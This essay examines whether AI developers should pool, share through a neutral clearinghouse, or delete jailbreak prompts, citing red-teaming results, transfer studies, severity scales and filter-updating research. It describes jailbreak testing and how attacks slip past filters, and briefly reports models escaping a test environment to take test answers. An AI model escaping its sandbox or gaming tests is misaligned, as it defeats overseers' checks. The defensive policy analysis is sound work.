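A policy of deleting jailbreaks would also give a company a respectable reason to get rid of evidence that could be used against it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting risks, because the records could later help victims prove negligence. The company could guard against this by deleting the prompt but keeping a permanent record of when it received the report, how severe the jailbreak was and when it finished the fix. An outside auditor would need to see the jailbreak before deletion, or others would have to trust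 the company's record.

### What the smallpox dispute adds

People have argued for decades over whether to destroy the smallpox virus, which is dangerous but which defenders might still need. In 1978, after the last natural case, the virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a medical photographer, Janet Parker. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Over the following years, laboratories destroyed their samples or sent them to two approved centres, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. Governments then had to decide what to do with these last official stocks.

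Donald Henderson, who had led the WHO's smallpox eradication campaign, wanted to destroy the remaining laboratory stocks of the virus. Countries had stopped routine vaccination, so an escape could spread through a population with little immunity. Scientists had also sequenced the virus's genome, which supporters of destruction thought would meet most research needs. And if every country agreed to give up the virus, nobody caught with it afterwards could claim a legitimate reason for having it.

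Those who wanted to keep the smallpox stocks answered that secret samples might exist elsewhere, and that if an enemy had the virus, defenders would need live samples to test drugs and vaccines. The fear of secret samples grew in the 1990s, when a defector described a Soviet programme to turn smallpox into a weapon. In 1999 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine concluded that developing antiviral drugs would require the live virus. Research with it later contributed to tecovirimat, a treatment the United States approved in 2018.

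Neither side won outright in the dispute over destroying the last stocks of smallpox virus. WHO bodies set destruction dates in 1993, 1995 and 1999, and all three passed with the stocks intact. In 1999 the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, allowed research to continue until 2002 at the latest, and in 2002 it extended the permission without a new date. Reviews in 2011 and 2014 didn't produce one either. At each deadline, keeping the virus a little longer seemed safer than destroying it, which nobody could reverse. A company that planned to delete jailbreaks "when they are no longer needed" would probably keep postponing too, because somebody on the safety team could always think of another test. Automatic deletion on a fixed date, unless a named person justifies an extension, would be harder to put off.

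Two later events weakened the idea that destruction would be final. In July 2014, US government scientists found six forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom at the National Institutes of Health in Maryland. The vials apparently dated from the 1950s, and tests showed that at least two contained live virus. The official count of two sites had been wrong for decades. In 2018, the virologist David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta reported that they had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments ordered from a company. Bostrom had noted in 2011 that the smallpox genome was public, so a skilled laboratory might be able to recreate the virus even if both official stocks were gone.

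Copies of a jailbreak prompt can survive in backups, chat logs and test scripts, or on a contractor's laptop, and they are much easier to overlook than a vial of virus. If a company deletes the prompt but keeps a full description of the method, someone could use the description to recreate the jailbreak, much as they could use a published genome to recreate a virus.

The comparison with smallpox fails in other respects, and most of the differences weaken the case for destroying jailbreaks. Smallpox no longer circulates, so destroying the official stocks might remove the virus from the world. But attackers may already be using a jailbreak that a company has on file, in which case deleting it takes it away only from the defender. There is also only one smallpox virus, whereas testers keep finding new jailbreaks, so deleting one removes a much smaller share of the danger. And a stored virus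 stays dangerous indefinitely, while a prompt usually stops working on hosted models as developers update them.

A jailbreak's harmful output is more like a vial of smallpox than its prompt is, because the output stays dangerous after developers block the jailbreak, and anyone with the skill can use it without an AI model. Defenders seldom need the output's full text, so developers could delete most harmful outputs soon after an expert grades them, even if they keep every prompt.

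## The case for limited sharing through a neutral body

A company with a working jailbreak could send the prompt only to developers whose models it works on, tell everyone else how serious the problem was, and delete the prompt once the affected developers have fixed their models. But one company can rarely find out which of its rivals' models are affected, and it has commercial reasons to be selective about what it tells them. Supporters of limited sharing therefore want a clearinghouse, a neutral body that receives reports, grades them and passes them to the affected developers.

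### What Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose

Barton-Cooper and Gleave's August 2026 plan starts with four reforms that developers could make without a new institution. Confidentiality agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but researchers could describe their findings in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. They could also inform governments and other affected developers.

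Developers would publish their rules for grading jailbreaks in enough detail for an outside expert, such as a biosecurity specialist, to apply them. Ideally, a researcher who disputed a grade could appeal to an independent expert. The company's leadership would have to approve overruling that expert, and the company would publish how often it overruled experts. Developers would accept reports year-round on many kinds of harm, instead of running contests that last a month or two and cover one product. They would also routinely exchange jailbreak data and defences, as the Frontier Model Forum's agreement already allows.

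The clearinghouse would come later and have four functions:

1. It would take in reports all year, after checking each researcher's identity and agreeing confidentiality terms.
2. It would grade each jailbreak against a standard that all the frontier developers had helped to write. Outside specialists would check whether the model's answers were really dangerous.
3. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same moment, under an embargo long enough for a reasonable fix. Meanwhile it would help developers exchange defences, for instance by hosting datasets for training classifiers.
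4. When the embargo ended, it would help the researcher publish with credit and pay a bounty from developers' contributions. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had suffered, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

This would solve the problem of a researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several models but has promised one company to stay silent. The plan leaves open how the clearinghouse would learn which developers are affected, though. If it sent every jailbreak to every member, it would be running a pool. To share less, it would have to try each jailbreak on each company's model first. If a jailbreak worked on two of six companies' models, the clearinghouse could then send it only to those two.

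A testing organisation can follow some of these rules without a clearinghouse. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which the non-profit AI evaluator adopted in August 2026, treats universal jailbreaks much like serious software flaws. Transluce generally tells the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is honestly trying to fix the flaw. It may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same flaw. It can withhold details that would mainly help malicious people, especially when the flaw is in an open-weight model that nobody can patch.

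Sixty days is generous for a typical classifier fix, but it could be too short for an attack that exploits a fundamental weakness. Transluce's policy also has a gap where its testers have the best access, because developers may require a non-disclosure agreement before granting it, and Transluce accepts that such an agreement can prevent it from following the policy.

### FLARE-AI

The idea of a central body for reporting AI flaws is older than the current dispute about jailbreaks. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) summarised a proposal by 34 experts for a Disclosure Coordination Center. Researchers would fill in a standard form describing the flaw, how to reproduce it and how often it appeared. The centre would send the form to everyone who might need to act, including developers, companies that build on their models, hosting platforms and government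 agencies. The public would learn of the flaw after a delay, which the centre could lengthen for sensitive cases.

Several of the same researchers then built a tool for the first part of this job. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found little consistency among them. One form had 7 fields and another 53, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. The researchers found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

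A person who uses the FLARE-AI reporting tool first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The tool refuses such material and directs the person to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the answers determine which questions come next. Six fields are compulsory, and a reporter can fill in up to about thirty. The tool then produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the models named in it. The reporter can send the same report to any or all of them. Without such a tool, notifying a dozen organisations can take a day or more, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

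FLARE-AI makes it easier to send reports, but it leaves grading and verification to the recipients and doesn't impose an embargo. This is a sensible division of labour for ordinary flaws, but with a universal jailbreak, one inexperienced reporter could send a working prompt to many organisations before anyone had judged how dangerous it was. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse the distribution system if it lacked proper access controls.

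Anyone can try FLARE-AI, but it isn't yet the routing system its designers intend. When it launched on 1 July 2026, Zhu and colleagues called it a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. A month later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still described it as early-stage and said it sends reports to CERT/CC, the centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. Its developers have tested early versions with security researchers but have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

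### SAFE

A much larger group of companies has proposed a scheme for sharing findings about incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and taken test answers from the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Within days, technology companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance, which published a draft of the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) on 4 August. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) names Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat as the lead drafters. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined the alliance.

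A SAFE member whose AI agent had broken into another organisation's system would notify that organisation as soon as possible. The member would send SAFE a confidential first report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and report on repairs within 90 days, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). If there were credible evidence that customers' data had been exposed, the member would have 72 hours to tell them, Cybersecurity Dive adds. SAFE would look for failures that recur across members and recommend controls. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) suggests that SAFE could also publish reusable tests and detection rules, so that other organisations could learn from an incident without seeing the original evidence.

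SAFE would help with jailbreaks only indirectly. It would require reports when AI systems enter other people's systems or expose confidential information, and for certain near misses. Jailbreaking a chatbot in a private test causes no such incident. When a jailbreak leads to one, members would have to preserve the prompts as evidence, which would add to the stock of working jailbreaks that someone has to guard.

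SAFE doesn't appear to be operating yet. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presented it as a draft open for comment. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 14 September that the alliance had joined the foundation, which gives the project an established host but doesn't bring in the missing developers.

### Who could run a neutral body

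SAFE's drafters modeled it on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots report their own mistakes in confidence so that NASA can warn others. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot who once reported himself to the system, argues that pilots trust it because NASA neither regulates them nor competes with their employers. SAFE would have no such neutral body, since its participants would run it and governments could only observe. It also lacks the limited immunity that pilots get for reporting.

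Under Accascina's rule for SAFE, reports would stay confidential and the lessons would be public, with narrow and temporary exceptions. The company involved could correct errors but couldn't decide alone what was safe to publish. The rule would be harder to apply to jailbreaks than to flying. Nobody is trying to cause a near miss, so NASA can safely explain how one happened. An equally clear explanation of a jailbreak could serve as instructions, so the exceptions would have to be wider, and companies could more easily cite security to hide an embarrassing failure.

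A government could run the clearinghouse instead. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wants the US government to collect reports of jailbreaks centrally and assess their severity. CNAS (2026) also recommends monthly meetings between developers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency (NSA). Government officials have no product to protect, but they aren't neutral in every respect. The NSA gathers intelligence by breaking into foreign computer systems, so it could want to use a good cyber jailbreak itself.

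### Grading a jailbreak before sharing it

Whoever runs the clearinghouse needs a consistent way to decide which jailbreaks are dangerous enough to restrict. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which Anthropic drafted with industry partners, is the most fully explained candidate. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* traces it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank software flaws. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores. The axes are much the same as those in the Frontier Model Forum's later framework.

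| Axis | What the assessor asks | What decides the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Top score if it matches or greatly speeds up an expert, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many different targets or tasks does it work on? | Zero if it works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work and skill does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Higher if the model does more of the work |
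| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Full score if it is public; zero if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret |

The total corresponds to a level of 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the jailbreak 0, however broad or easy it is.

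An assessor can raise the calculated level, for instance if several open jailbreaks are worse in combination, but can't lower it. This makes it harder for a company to play down a flaw in its own model. The company could still choose low scores on the four axes, which is why Barton-Cooper and Gleave want somebody else to do the grading.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. Suppose a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month and no other tool could have. The capability gain would have been large. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the gain is zero, because an attacker could already find it with any security scanner.

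The rule against lowering a score applies within one assessment, so it doesn't conflict with this example. But a clearinghouse that scored each jailbreak only once would soon have many outdated scores. If it rescored them every few months, it could relax the restrictions on those that no longer gave attackers anything new. Rescoring could also show that a jailbreak had become more dangerous, perhaps because it worked on a newer and more capable model.

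A different problem is that sharing a jailbreak can raise its discoverability score. A prompt that one trusted researcher keeps secret scores zero. Once the clearinghouse gives it to six companies, an attacker has more places to steal it from, and if it becomes public it gets the full score. The grade that justified sharing the jailbreak could then be too low. An assessor could avoid this by scoring discoverability as if every intended recipient already had the prompt.

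Secrecy can also make a company's record look better than it deserves. A non-disclosure agreement that keeps a jailbreak confidential lowers the jailbreak's discoverability score, and so may lower its total score. The first three axes are a better guide for deciding how large a bounty to pay or how urgently to repair a model.

Severity alone can't determine who should receive a jailbreak, because a critical one that works on a single model has little value to other developers. A medium-severity jailbreak that works on ten models could be well worth sharing. The clearinghouse would also need to know whether each recipient's model is vulnerable and whether that company could do anything about it. The severity scale covers only cyber misuse, so biological jailbreaks would need separate criteria.

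### What developers could share instead of the prompt

Even a developer whose model is vulnerable may not need the exact prompt. It could receive a description of the method, a classifier another company trained to block the attack, or a fingerprint that identifies copies of the prompt. The clearinghouse could also test the model itself and share only the result with the developer.

| What the developer receives | What stays secret | What the defender loses |
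|---|---|---|
| Description of the method | The exact wording and the harmful outputs | A ready-made test of its own model |
| Trained classifier | The attack examples used in training | An understanding of the attack and control over false alarms |
| Fingerprints | The readable text of the prompt | Protection against reworded versions |
| Test result | The prompt and the method, if the developer can't see the test | The details it needs for a fix |

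A description of a jailbreak can stay dangerous for longer than the prompt itself if an expert has it, even though sharing only the description seems like the natural compromise. The risk depends mostly on the level of detail. A full sequence of steps is almost the jailbreak itself, but knowing the general type of attack may be enough for a developer's testers to work out where to look.

A trained classifier gives the recipient a defence without the attack examples used to train it. It may not fit the recipient's system well, since companies differ in which requests they allow and how many false alarms they tolerate. A copy could also leak, and an attacker who had one could test thousands of prompts against it without any company noticing. The shared datasets that Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest could reduce these problems if developers trained their own classifiers on the clearinghouse's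 computers and took away only the trained classifiers. Each company could then set its own limits, and the attack examples would stay in one place.

With testing on request, the clearinghouse runs the jailbreak and reports whether it worked. This would suit a small developer that can't guard a collection of dangerous prompts. However, the developer of a hosted model can normally read the conversations on its servers, including the test. To keep the prompt secret, the developer would have to stop logging the tester's conversations or hand over a copy of the model, and few companies would do either for an outside body they didn't trust.

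Engineers can also fix very little if they learn only that a jailbreak worked. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes a more useful arrangement, in which government testers found universal jailbreaks and explained the weaknesses behind them. Anthropic used those details to improve its filters.

Under its policy, Transluce aims to give the developer representative examples of a flaw, but it may hold back some of the attack prompts and use them to test the fix once the developer announces one. If the fix is a new classifier that blocks the examples the developer saw but misses the others, the developer has only taught it to recognise particular wordings. A clearinghouse could share examples and test fixes in this way for every member.

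### Fingerprints for terrorist videos and dangerous DNA

Companies in other industries already use fingerprints to warn each other about material they don't want to pass around. In 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of hashes of terrorist images and videos. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. When one company finds a terrorist video, it adds the video's hash to the database, and the others can check uploads against that hash without receiving the video. Each company decides whether to remove a match. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism now manages the database.

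The 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, exposed a weakness of this method. The gunman broadcast the killings live, and other people then cropped, re-recorded and edited the video to get it past the filters. The companies shared hashes of more than 800 visibly different versions. A jailbreak is easier to alter than a video because an attacker can change every sentence as long as the model still complies.

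With an ordinary hash, changing a single letter of a prompt prevents a match. Developers could instead use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to find prompts that say similar things in different words. But embeddings reveal more than hashes do. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues at Cornell University exactly reconstructed 92% of short passages from their embeddings. A leaked database of embeddings could therefore reveal parts of the jailbreaks.

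Companies that make DNA to order face a similar problem, since a public list of every dangerous sequence would help someone build a pathogen. SecureDNA, a free screening system developed by an international group of researchers, breaks each order into short fragments and compares them with a list of hazards in encrypted form. The operator can't read the customer's order, and the DNA company can't read the list. Several servers hold parts of the secret key, so an attacker who breaks into one of them can't recover the whole key. The list also includes altered fragments that the researchers predict would still be dangerous.

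A clearinghouse could copy the encryption and the divided key, but it would find variants harder to predict. A virus stops working if someone changes too much of its DNA, which limits the alterations SecureDNA has to cover. Language allows many more ways to make the same request. Fingerprints would therefore be a poor main defence against jailbreaks, though they could still work as an alarm. If a request at one company matched a prompt that only one researcher and another developer were supposed to have, both developers would want to know quickly, because the prompt would have either leaked or been found independently.

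### Access tiers and deletion dates

The neutral body could combine these forms of sharing in tiers. The public would see the number of jailbreaks, their grades and the time each developer took to fix them. All members would learn the general type of attack and whether their own models had failed. Only developers with a vulnerable model would receive the prompt, and only if they could show that they stored it securely. Harmful outputs would go to the specialists who grade them and, when an output reveals a software flaw, to the maker of that software.

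Developers of open-weight models would not fit easily into this system, because an early warning could help them strengthen only their next release. A description or a test result might be enough for that.

Each tier also needs a deletion date. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an embargo but no date for recipients to delete their copies. At the invented leak risk of 2% per holder per year, six companies that each keep a jailbreak for five years have a 45% risk of at least one leak. If the companies delete their copies after a month and only the clearinghouse keeps one for five years, the risk is about 10.5% (1 − 0.98⁵·⁵). If the clearinghouse deletes its copy after one year, the risk falls to 3% (1 − 0.98¹·⁵).

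This calculation assumes that the clearinghouse is no more likely to leak than any other holder. Critics can reasonably reply that a collection of the industry's best jailbreaks would be an exceptionally valuable target, and that a single break-in could expose all of them. If the clearinghouse's annual risk of a leak were 10% instead of 2%, keeping a jailbreak for five years would carry a total risk of about 42%, nearly as high as with full pooling. Deleting it after one year would reduce that to about 11%, so a higher risk of theft strengthens the case for early deletion.

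Longpre and colleagues accept that a central store of flaws would attract attackers, so they designed FLARE-AI not to keep reports centrally. This removes one target, but every recipient still has its own copy. The design also makes it harder for the tool to do a clearinghouse's other work, such as spotting duplicates, tracking embargoes or measuring how long fixes take.

A clearinghouse could instead keep an index that records each jailbreak's grade, the affected models, the date of the fix and who holds the prompt. The finder would keep the prompt and release it to a vulnerable developer when the clearinghouse asked. Anyone who stole the index would learn which models had been weak and which finders to attack next for the prompts. That information is still valuable, but much less dangerous than a set of working prompts. But the clearinghouse would depend on every finder to store prompts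 safely and answer its requests promptly.

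## How much one developer's jailbreaks help another defend its models

Pooling jailbreaks is more useful if a jailbreak that works on one developer's model usually works on others, and if a developer that receives it can quickly use it to build a defence. Researchers have tested these two conditions separately, mostly on small or old models. Nobody has published a test with a real pool of jailbreaks from several developers.

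### Why jailbreaks transfer between models

The most detailed evidence on transfer comes from *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025). The researchers applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts. They collected ten answers to each prompt from each of 20 open-weight models in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Another AI model scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much it helped with the harmful request. A jailbreak's strength on a model was its average score over the ten answers. It counted as a success on a second model if just one of that model's ten answers scored at least 0.5.

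The researchers suspected that jailbreaks transfer between models that process text in similar ways. As a model reads a prompt, it converts the text into long lists of numbers, its internal representations, and prompts that the model treats as alike get similar numbers. Angell and colleagues gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and found, for each prompt, the 100 others with the closest representations. They then calculated the similarity of two models as

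similarity = neighbour pairs found in both models ÷ neighbour pairs found in at least one.

The score ranges from 0, when two models share no neighbours for any prompt, to 1, when they share all of them for every prompt. If they share 60 of every 100 neighbours, the score is 60 ÷ 140, or about 0.43.

For each of the 380 pairs of models, the researchers checked how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on the other. The prediction was good for every pair of very similar models and for some pairs that were not similar. Similarity and transfer were more closely linked among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which is some reason to expect the link to hold in larger models too.

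Similar models might share jailbreaks for some other reason, such as equally weak safety training, so the researchers changed the similarity directly. In three pairings of models from different families, they trained one model to imitate the other's answers to harmless questions. In one pairing, this raised the similarity from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the models went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to about 59. In all three pairings, jailbreaks that were strong against the imitator then worked better on the model it had imitated.

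These results support the idea that models share weaknesses because they represent text in similar ways. They don't show how often jailbreaks transfer, because a jailbreak's strength on one model can predict its success on another very well even when few prompts succeed there. The study also included no commercial systems or classifiers. Angell and colleagues argue that developers should rely more on classifiers outside the model, since safety training is unlikely to remove a weakness that comes from the representations. If two companies take this advice, their models could share a weakness that an attacker can exploit at one company but not the other.

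Defenders might also be able to use transfer. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) examines whether jailbreaks aimed at large models also work on much smaller ones. If they do, a developer could try a suspicious prompt on a small model, which takes less compute to run, before letting the large one answer.

### Transfer to commercial systems

The "tens to hundreds" of universal jailbreaks that Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention come from FAR.AI's full report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The testers collected 67 simple techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 jailbreaks. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose the other 500. They tried all 1,500 on models from four companies, with harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological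 and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. After two rounds of screening, a jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

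Many of the same jailbreaks worked on both Grok and Gemini. Of the 500 expert combinations, 385 broke Grok and 231 broke Gemini, so at least 116 must have broken both, though perhaps in different areas. That is half of those that broke Gemini. If the two models' weaknesses were unrelated, chance alone would produce an overlap of about 178 (500 × 0.77 × 0.46), so these totals can't show that the weaknesses have a common cause. Either way, a warning from one company would have been useful to the other.

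None of the 448 combinations that broke Grok was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The previous Anthropic and OpenAI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, held up equally well. Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards come from more than a year of work on layered defences. They tested each system as a whole, so they can't say whether the models or the classifiers stopped the attacks.

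On this evidence, the best-defended companies would gain little from jailbreaks that work on weaker systems. The test can't show whether a jailbreak that beats Anthropic's defences would also beat OpenAI's, because no jailbreak in the test beat either. That question matters more for the Frontier Model Forum, which has both companies as members.

The test also used only fixed prompts, leaving out attacks that adjust to the target's answers. Those attacks take more resources but can do better against strong defences. The automatic scoring missed nearly a quarter of the successful jailbreaks in a sample that people checked by hand, so the true totals are probably higher.

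A smaller experiment also found little transfer to leading models. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that an image-based attack developed on a small open-weight model raised GPT-5's rate of harmful answers only from 24% to 26%, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fewer harmful answers with the attack than without it. The researchers attribute this to the difference in size between the small model and the targets. Jailbreaks developed on small open-weight models do sometimes work on the most advanced systems, as the CyberScoop guest described, but not reliably.

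What a pool should contain depends on which part of a jailbreak transfers. Timm and colleagues rewrote the public jailbreaks they found because they expected developers to have blocked the exact wording already. They think the underlying mechanism is what transfers. They didn't test the original wording for comparison, but they found that some techniques helped against both weak models in every area, while others helped only in some. A developer that receives a prompt without a description of the method would have to work out which parts of the prompt matter.

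### Jailbreaks that outlast a model version

A jailbreak can also remain useful to defenders after the model it was made for has been replaced. FAR.AI ran the same combinations of techniques on Grok 4.3 and its successor, Grok 4.5. The expert set contained ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four areas, it contained about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. SpaceXAI had apparently improved its defences against biological misuse without fixing the weaknesses that the same techniques exploited in the other areas.

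OpenAI's models are a less clear example. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) describes an attack that succeeded on 75% of a standard set of harmful requests with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but only 36 to 38% in a later test on GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers had told developers about the attack between the two tests. Their report may have helped, but Sol is also a newer model with other improvements, so the test can't show how much of the drop was due to the report. Such figures are also uncertain. For a second version of the attack, one automatic judge put the success rate on Sol at 8% and another put it at 50%.

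A developer that receives an old jailbreak from a rival should try it on each new model it releases, even if the jailbreak failed on the previous one. Testing an old jailbreak takes little effort compared with searching for a new attack.

### Training a filter from one example

Once a company knows that a jailbreak works on its model, it still has to block the variations that attackers will try next. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether a company could do this after seeing only one successful example of each attack. Their best method had four steps:

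1. Take one successful jailbreak for each of six known methods of attack.
2. Ask a language model to summarise how the example works, then write a similar jailbreak for a different harmful request.
3. Repeat this until there are 1,000 attempted variants for each method.
4. Train a filter on the variants together with ordinary harmless requests, and set its threshold so that it refuses harmless requests about as often as before.

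The filter checked each prompt before it reached the model. The researchers tested it with GPT-4o and two small open-weight models. On new prompts that used the same methods, it cut the attackers' success rate by an average of 99.6%. On altered versions of the methods, which the filter hadn't seen, it cut the rate by 93.6%. An attack that had worked half the time would work about 0.2% of the time in its original form and 3.2% in its altered form.

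Most of the benefit came from the variants. When the researchers only repeated the original example during training, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time on average. With 1,000 variants per method, they succeeded about 1.3% of the time. Anthropic's classifiers later improved in a similar way when the company trained them on variants of earlier jailbreaks.

This supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim, against Google, that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. It also means even a small pool could be useful, since a recipient can make its own variants. An attacker who stole one example could also make variants.

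The altered versions in the test were fairly mild, however. The researchers wrote them in advance, for instance by disguising a request with a different code, whereas real attackers would keep probing the new filter until something got through. Peng and colleagues warn that people who know how a company updates its filter might design attacks around the process. They add that fast repair works best when each failure does little harm. If a single answer can cause a disaster, a company that discovers the jailbreak through an attack will fix it too late, but one that learned of it from a rival might still fix it in time.

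### How quickly a filter goes out of date

Filters need new examples because attackers change their methods. In *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues measured how quickly a filter gets worse without them. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated between February and December 2023. When they trained a filter on the first month of data and left it unchanged for the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

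They then retrained the detector every week and used each version to check the following week's requests. In one experiment, they trained it on the correct label for every past request, as if a person had read them all. In another, they trained it on the labels it had predicted itself. The table shows the share of jailbreaks each detector caught when allowed to flag 0.3% of harmless requests by mistake.

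| Updates to the detector | First month labelled by people | Only first week labelled by people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 95.5% |
| Weekly, with correct labels | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Weekly, with its own labels | 99.8% | 97.3% |

The detector started with a month of good data and kept up with new jailbreaks without further human labels. This somewhat weakens the case for pooling. A developer with plenty of users sees new jailbreaks in its own traffic and may be able to keep its filter current without help from rivals, as long as the new jailbreaks resemble the old ones.

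The detector did much worse on attacks unlike any in its training data. When Piet and colleagues tried two automated attack methods from outside the dataset, it caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that drew a harmful answer. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports a similar weakness in Llama Guard, a widely used open filter. Llama Guard blocked 72% of plain harmful requests, but only 12 to 50% when the same kind of request was disguised in one of three unfamiliar ways. An example from another company would be most valuable in cases like these, because the recipient's own filter would probably have missed the attack.

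Piet and colleagues also built a monitor that can find some new attacks without an example. When a model gives a harmful answer, the monitor separates the suspected jailbreak from the request and tries it with ten other harmful requests. If the jailbreak works for several kinds of harm, the monitor flags it. It caught 51% of the harmful cases from one of the two automated methods and 79% from the other. The detector did far worse, but the monitor can find a jailbreak only after someone has used it successfully.

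The dataset probably makes keeping up with jailbreaks look easier than it is. The researchers made about 3,000 of its jailbreaks by drawing at random from only 76 on a single website and combining them with different harmful requests. They used votes on that site to estimate how the popularity of each of the 76 changed. They also assumed attackers didn't know about the detector, but people who attack a leading model in 2026 are likely to assume it has one.

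### Filters that update themselves

Two projects from 2026 bring these methods closer to daily use. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Chinese universities and the security company Sangfor, describes a filter that has protected Sangfor's customers since April. When Sangfor's staff confirm a new threat, they give the system a description of it and at least 30 examples. The system generates about 4,000 training samples, half of them harmless, checks them, and retrains the filter.

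An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work. The old manual process took 40 to 90 hours, and staff could handle only three or four new threats a month. In its first two months, the automated system handled 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over, roughly twice the old rate. Sangfor used its own tests to decide when the filter was good enough to release, so the result shows that the company can update quickly but is weaker evidence of how long each fix held.

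Sangfor's staff get their examples from customers, internal testers, new research papers and security forums. The company found enough material for each update without drawing on rival developers. A pool would help only if it supplied attacks that these sources miss or provide later.

Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) built something closer to a shared collection in *GuardrailAgent*. Their filter stores public jailbreak prompts, summaries of methods from research papers, and examples of harmful answers. It compares each new prompt with the three most similar stored prompts, and then with the summaries. If the prompt passes, the filter checks the model's answer. When it catches a jailbreak only at this last stage, it adds the jailbreak to the store so that it can block similar prompts earlier.

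With a full store, the filter caught 93.9% of jailbreaks aimed at one of the test models, compared with 72% for Llama Guard 4. When it started with an empty store, its detection rate rose from 3% to 80% after an average of about 90 jailbreaks. These are large gains, but all three models it protected were old and weakly defended, including GPT-3.5. The filter also did better on familiar jailbreaks, catching every prompt built from two well-known templates but only 70 to 91% of those from two methods that keep rewriting a prompt in response to the model's answers.

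The collection of prompts behind GuardrailAgent is public, so any developer can already download it without a rival's help. The experiment therefore does not show how much a closed pool would add.

### When one company's defence doesn't suit another

Companies could also share finished defences and keep the jailbreaks private. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, tested how well this works across 82 models from 24 providers. Their defence was to put one example of an attack, followed by a refusal, in front of every prompt. For each of 23 models, they picked the most effective of 220 such examples, then tried it on other models.

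The defences worked less well the more the two models differed in their answers to a common set of questions. A defence from another model by the same company did no better than one from a model chosen at random. It cut the attack success rate by 29 percentage points, compared with 33 for a defence from the model with the most similar answers. Under stricter scoring, the difference between those two was only about one point.

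The same study suggests an industry wouldn't need a separate defence for every model. Defences from three well-chosen models gave at least 93% of the benefit of choosing from all 23. But the defence tested, a single example placed in front of a prompt, is much cruder than the classifiers leading developers use, and Helm and colleagues caution that their findings may not extend to other kinds of defence.

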